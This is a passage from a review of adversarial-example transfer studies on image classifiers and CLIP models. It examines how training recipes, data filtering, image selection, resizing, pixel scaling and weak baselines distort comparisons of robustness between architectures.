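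Awad and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarially trained sources doesn't depend on architecture. However, in ViT-to-ViT transfer to a standard victim, the standard source transferred better by 5.5 points. They attribute this exception to similar features in the two transformers. Only one pair of models was tested, ViT-Tiny and ViT-B/16, so the result is little evidence about Vision Transformers in general.

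The two training conditions also differ in more than the use of adversarial examples. The standard models came ready-made from TensorFlow's model library, while Awad and colleagues trained the robust ones themselves. Although the paper describes its adversarial training as identical across architectures, its appendix lists different recipes. The convolutional networks were trained using SGD with early stopping and no extra augmentation, while the Vision Transformers were trained using Adam with random crops for a fixed 300 epochs. Comparisons within a row of the table are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

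*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends testing transfer between robust and non-robust models of the same architecture to avoid attributing an effect of training to architecture.

### CLIP models trained on different data

A CLIP model also depends on which captioned images its developers collected. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP models with ViT-L/14 encoders, each trained on different data. Their attacks were colour shifts, geometric masks, new backgrounds, artistic versions of objects, and common corruptions such as blur. None of the attacks used gradients or a source model. Success rates, counting only images that the model had labelled correctly beforehand, were:

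| Training data | Image-caption pairs | Average over all attacks | Colour (hue) shift | Heaviest circle mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% | 16.1% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 14.5% | 77.3% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 24.0% | 10.8% | 87.7% |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M (EVA-02) | 2 billion | 18.5% | 11.5% | 69.8% |

Zimmerli and colleagues treat the four architectures as identical and credit EVA-02's lead to its mixture of data sources. But EVA-02 uses a modified Vision Transformer that was pre-trained separately, so its lead may have little to do with the captions. The other three models differ by only about 3 points on average.

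The choice of training data affected results on individual attacks more than the average result. DFN-2B, whose developers filtered their data for quality, resisted colour shifts better than either MetaCLIP model but did worst of all under the heaviest circle mask. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects. If so, two CLIP models with the same architecture could have different weaknesses because their developers filtered the training data differently.

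Zimmerli and colleagues studied 36 models. After they accounted for model size, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of only 0.5 points in attack success, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Without that adjustment, the drop associated with data was 3.2 points, because larger models usually have more training data. Someone comparing a small ResNet with a large CLIP model could easily mistake this effect of size for one of data.

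Training had a much larger effect when it resembled the attack. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for three more passes over ImageNet, with geometric masks on half of the photographs. On a simple ten-class test with a denser and more opaque mask, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.2% to 87.2%. ViT-B/16 scored 59.5% and a CLIP model 69.1%. Most of the improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours.

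These experiments show that training data can change a model's robustness, but they don't measure the transfer of small gradient-based perturbations. A direct test would be to compute an attack on one source model and apply it to several CLIP models that differ only in their training data.

### Starting accuracy and the choice of images

Some gaps depend on whether researchers compare accuracy after the attack or the drop in accuracy. In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks from adversarially trained sources reduced adversarially trained victims from an average of 64.3% accuracy to 13.16%, and standard victims from an average of 78.3% to 26.58%. Both groups lost between 51 and 52 percentage points, but Awad and colleagues take the robust models' lower final accuracy as a sign that they share a weakness.

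The robust victims did worse when measured by the share of starting accuracy they kept, which was 20% against 34%. Both measures are valid, but readers can't calculate this share if a paper reports only accuracy under attack.

Using only images that every model labels correctly removes this problem. Yu and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 images that all seven of their source models got right.

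As in the query tests on CLIP, filtering is likely to lower success rates, because photographs that several models all label correctly are probably easier than average. Adding one weak model to the group removes more of the hard photographs from every model's test. Yu and colleagues' filter covered only 7 of their 18 victims, so rates for the other 11 may still include errors those models made before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* applies its filter to every system it compares.

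### Resizing and pixel scales

An adversarial image has to fit the victim's input size. Enlarging a 224-pixel image to 299 pixels creates new pixels between the old ones, usually by averaging their neighbours. If one pixel's perturbation is +16 and its neighbour's is −16, a new pixel halfway between them gets 0, while a broad patch of +16 stays at +16. Resizing can therefore weaken fine noise before the victim's architecture affects the result.

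Input size may have affected one of Yu and colleagues' findings. PGD examples computed on a ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 49.0% of images and VGG-16 on 40.9%, but Inception-v3 on only 12.2%. They suggest that Inception-v3's unusual arrangement of filters protects it, but it was also the only victim model that took 299-pixel images. Testing it on perturbations computed at 299 pixels would help show whether the filters or the input size explains the lower rate.

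The scale of the pixel values can cause a much larger error. Awad and colleagues point out that some models in TensorFlow's library expect values from 0 to 255, while others, such as MobileNet, expect values from −1 to 1. A budget of 1 allows only an invisible change on the first scale, but on the second it is half the full range, equivalent to about 128/255, and would ruin the image. They added a conversion layer to every model that lacked one, so that the same budget allowed the same size of change for each architecture.

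### Weak attacks and unequal comparisons

The choice of attack can also change the apparent gap between architectures. Yu and colleagues tested two attacks that alter how gradients flow back through a ResNet-50. LinBP skips some activation functions, and SGM gives more weight to the skip connections. LinBP fooled VGG-16 more often than SGM did (91.5% against 85.4%), but SGM fooled ViT-B/16 more often (13.4% against 9.5%). As a result, VGG-16 was fooled almost ten times as often as ViT-B/16 with LinBP, but only about six times as often with SGM.

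Yu and colleagues argue that tests on convolutional networks alone have exaggerated how well attacks transfer. Their strictest test counts an adversarial example only if it fools all 18 victim models, which include transformers and two less common types of network. DIM had the highest success rate, 5.56%, with examples computed on ViT-B/16. No attack computed on a ResNet-50 exceeded 1.22%. Later attacks fool a Vision Transformer on most images, so these low rates reflect the limits of 2023 attacks more than the robustness of the victim models.

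Using only undefended source models causes an error in the other direction. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) modelled an attacker who can choose both the attack and the source model. When the attacker could also choose defended sources, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet.

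Weak baselines also make new methods look better than they are. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) re-examined a query attack called ODS-RGF in *SoK*, their review of 164 attacks. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the older Square Attack, but it also used four source models, while the Square Attack used none. When they gave the Square Attack the same source models, trying transferred examples first and using queries only on the images where those failed, its average fell to 117 queries.

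Comparing attacks at a fixed number of iterations can be just as unfair. Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks on DenseNet-201 for the usual 40 iterations and then for much longer. The success rate of one attack, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. This attack did slightly worse than a slower one after 100 iterations, but did better when both had 30 minutes per batch, because it completed about twice as many iterations in that time.

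The attacker can't tell when to stop by watching the source model. In the same tests, the attacks fooled the source almost immediately, long before their success on the victim stopped rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten untargeted iterations, even though the loss on the source kept growing. The best stopping point therefore differs between victims, and a study that uses one setting for a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and CLIP may come closer to the best attack on one than on the others.
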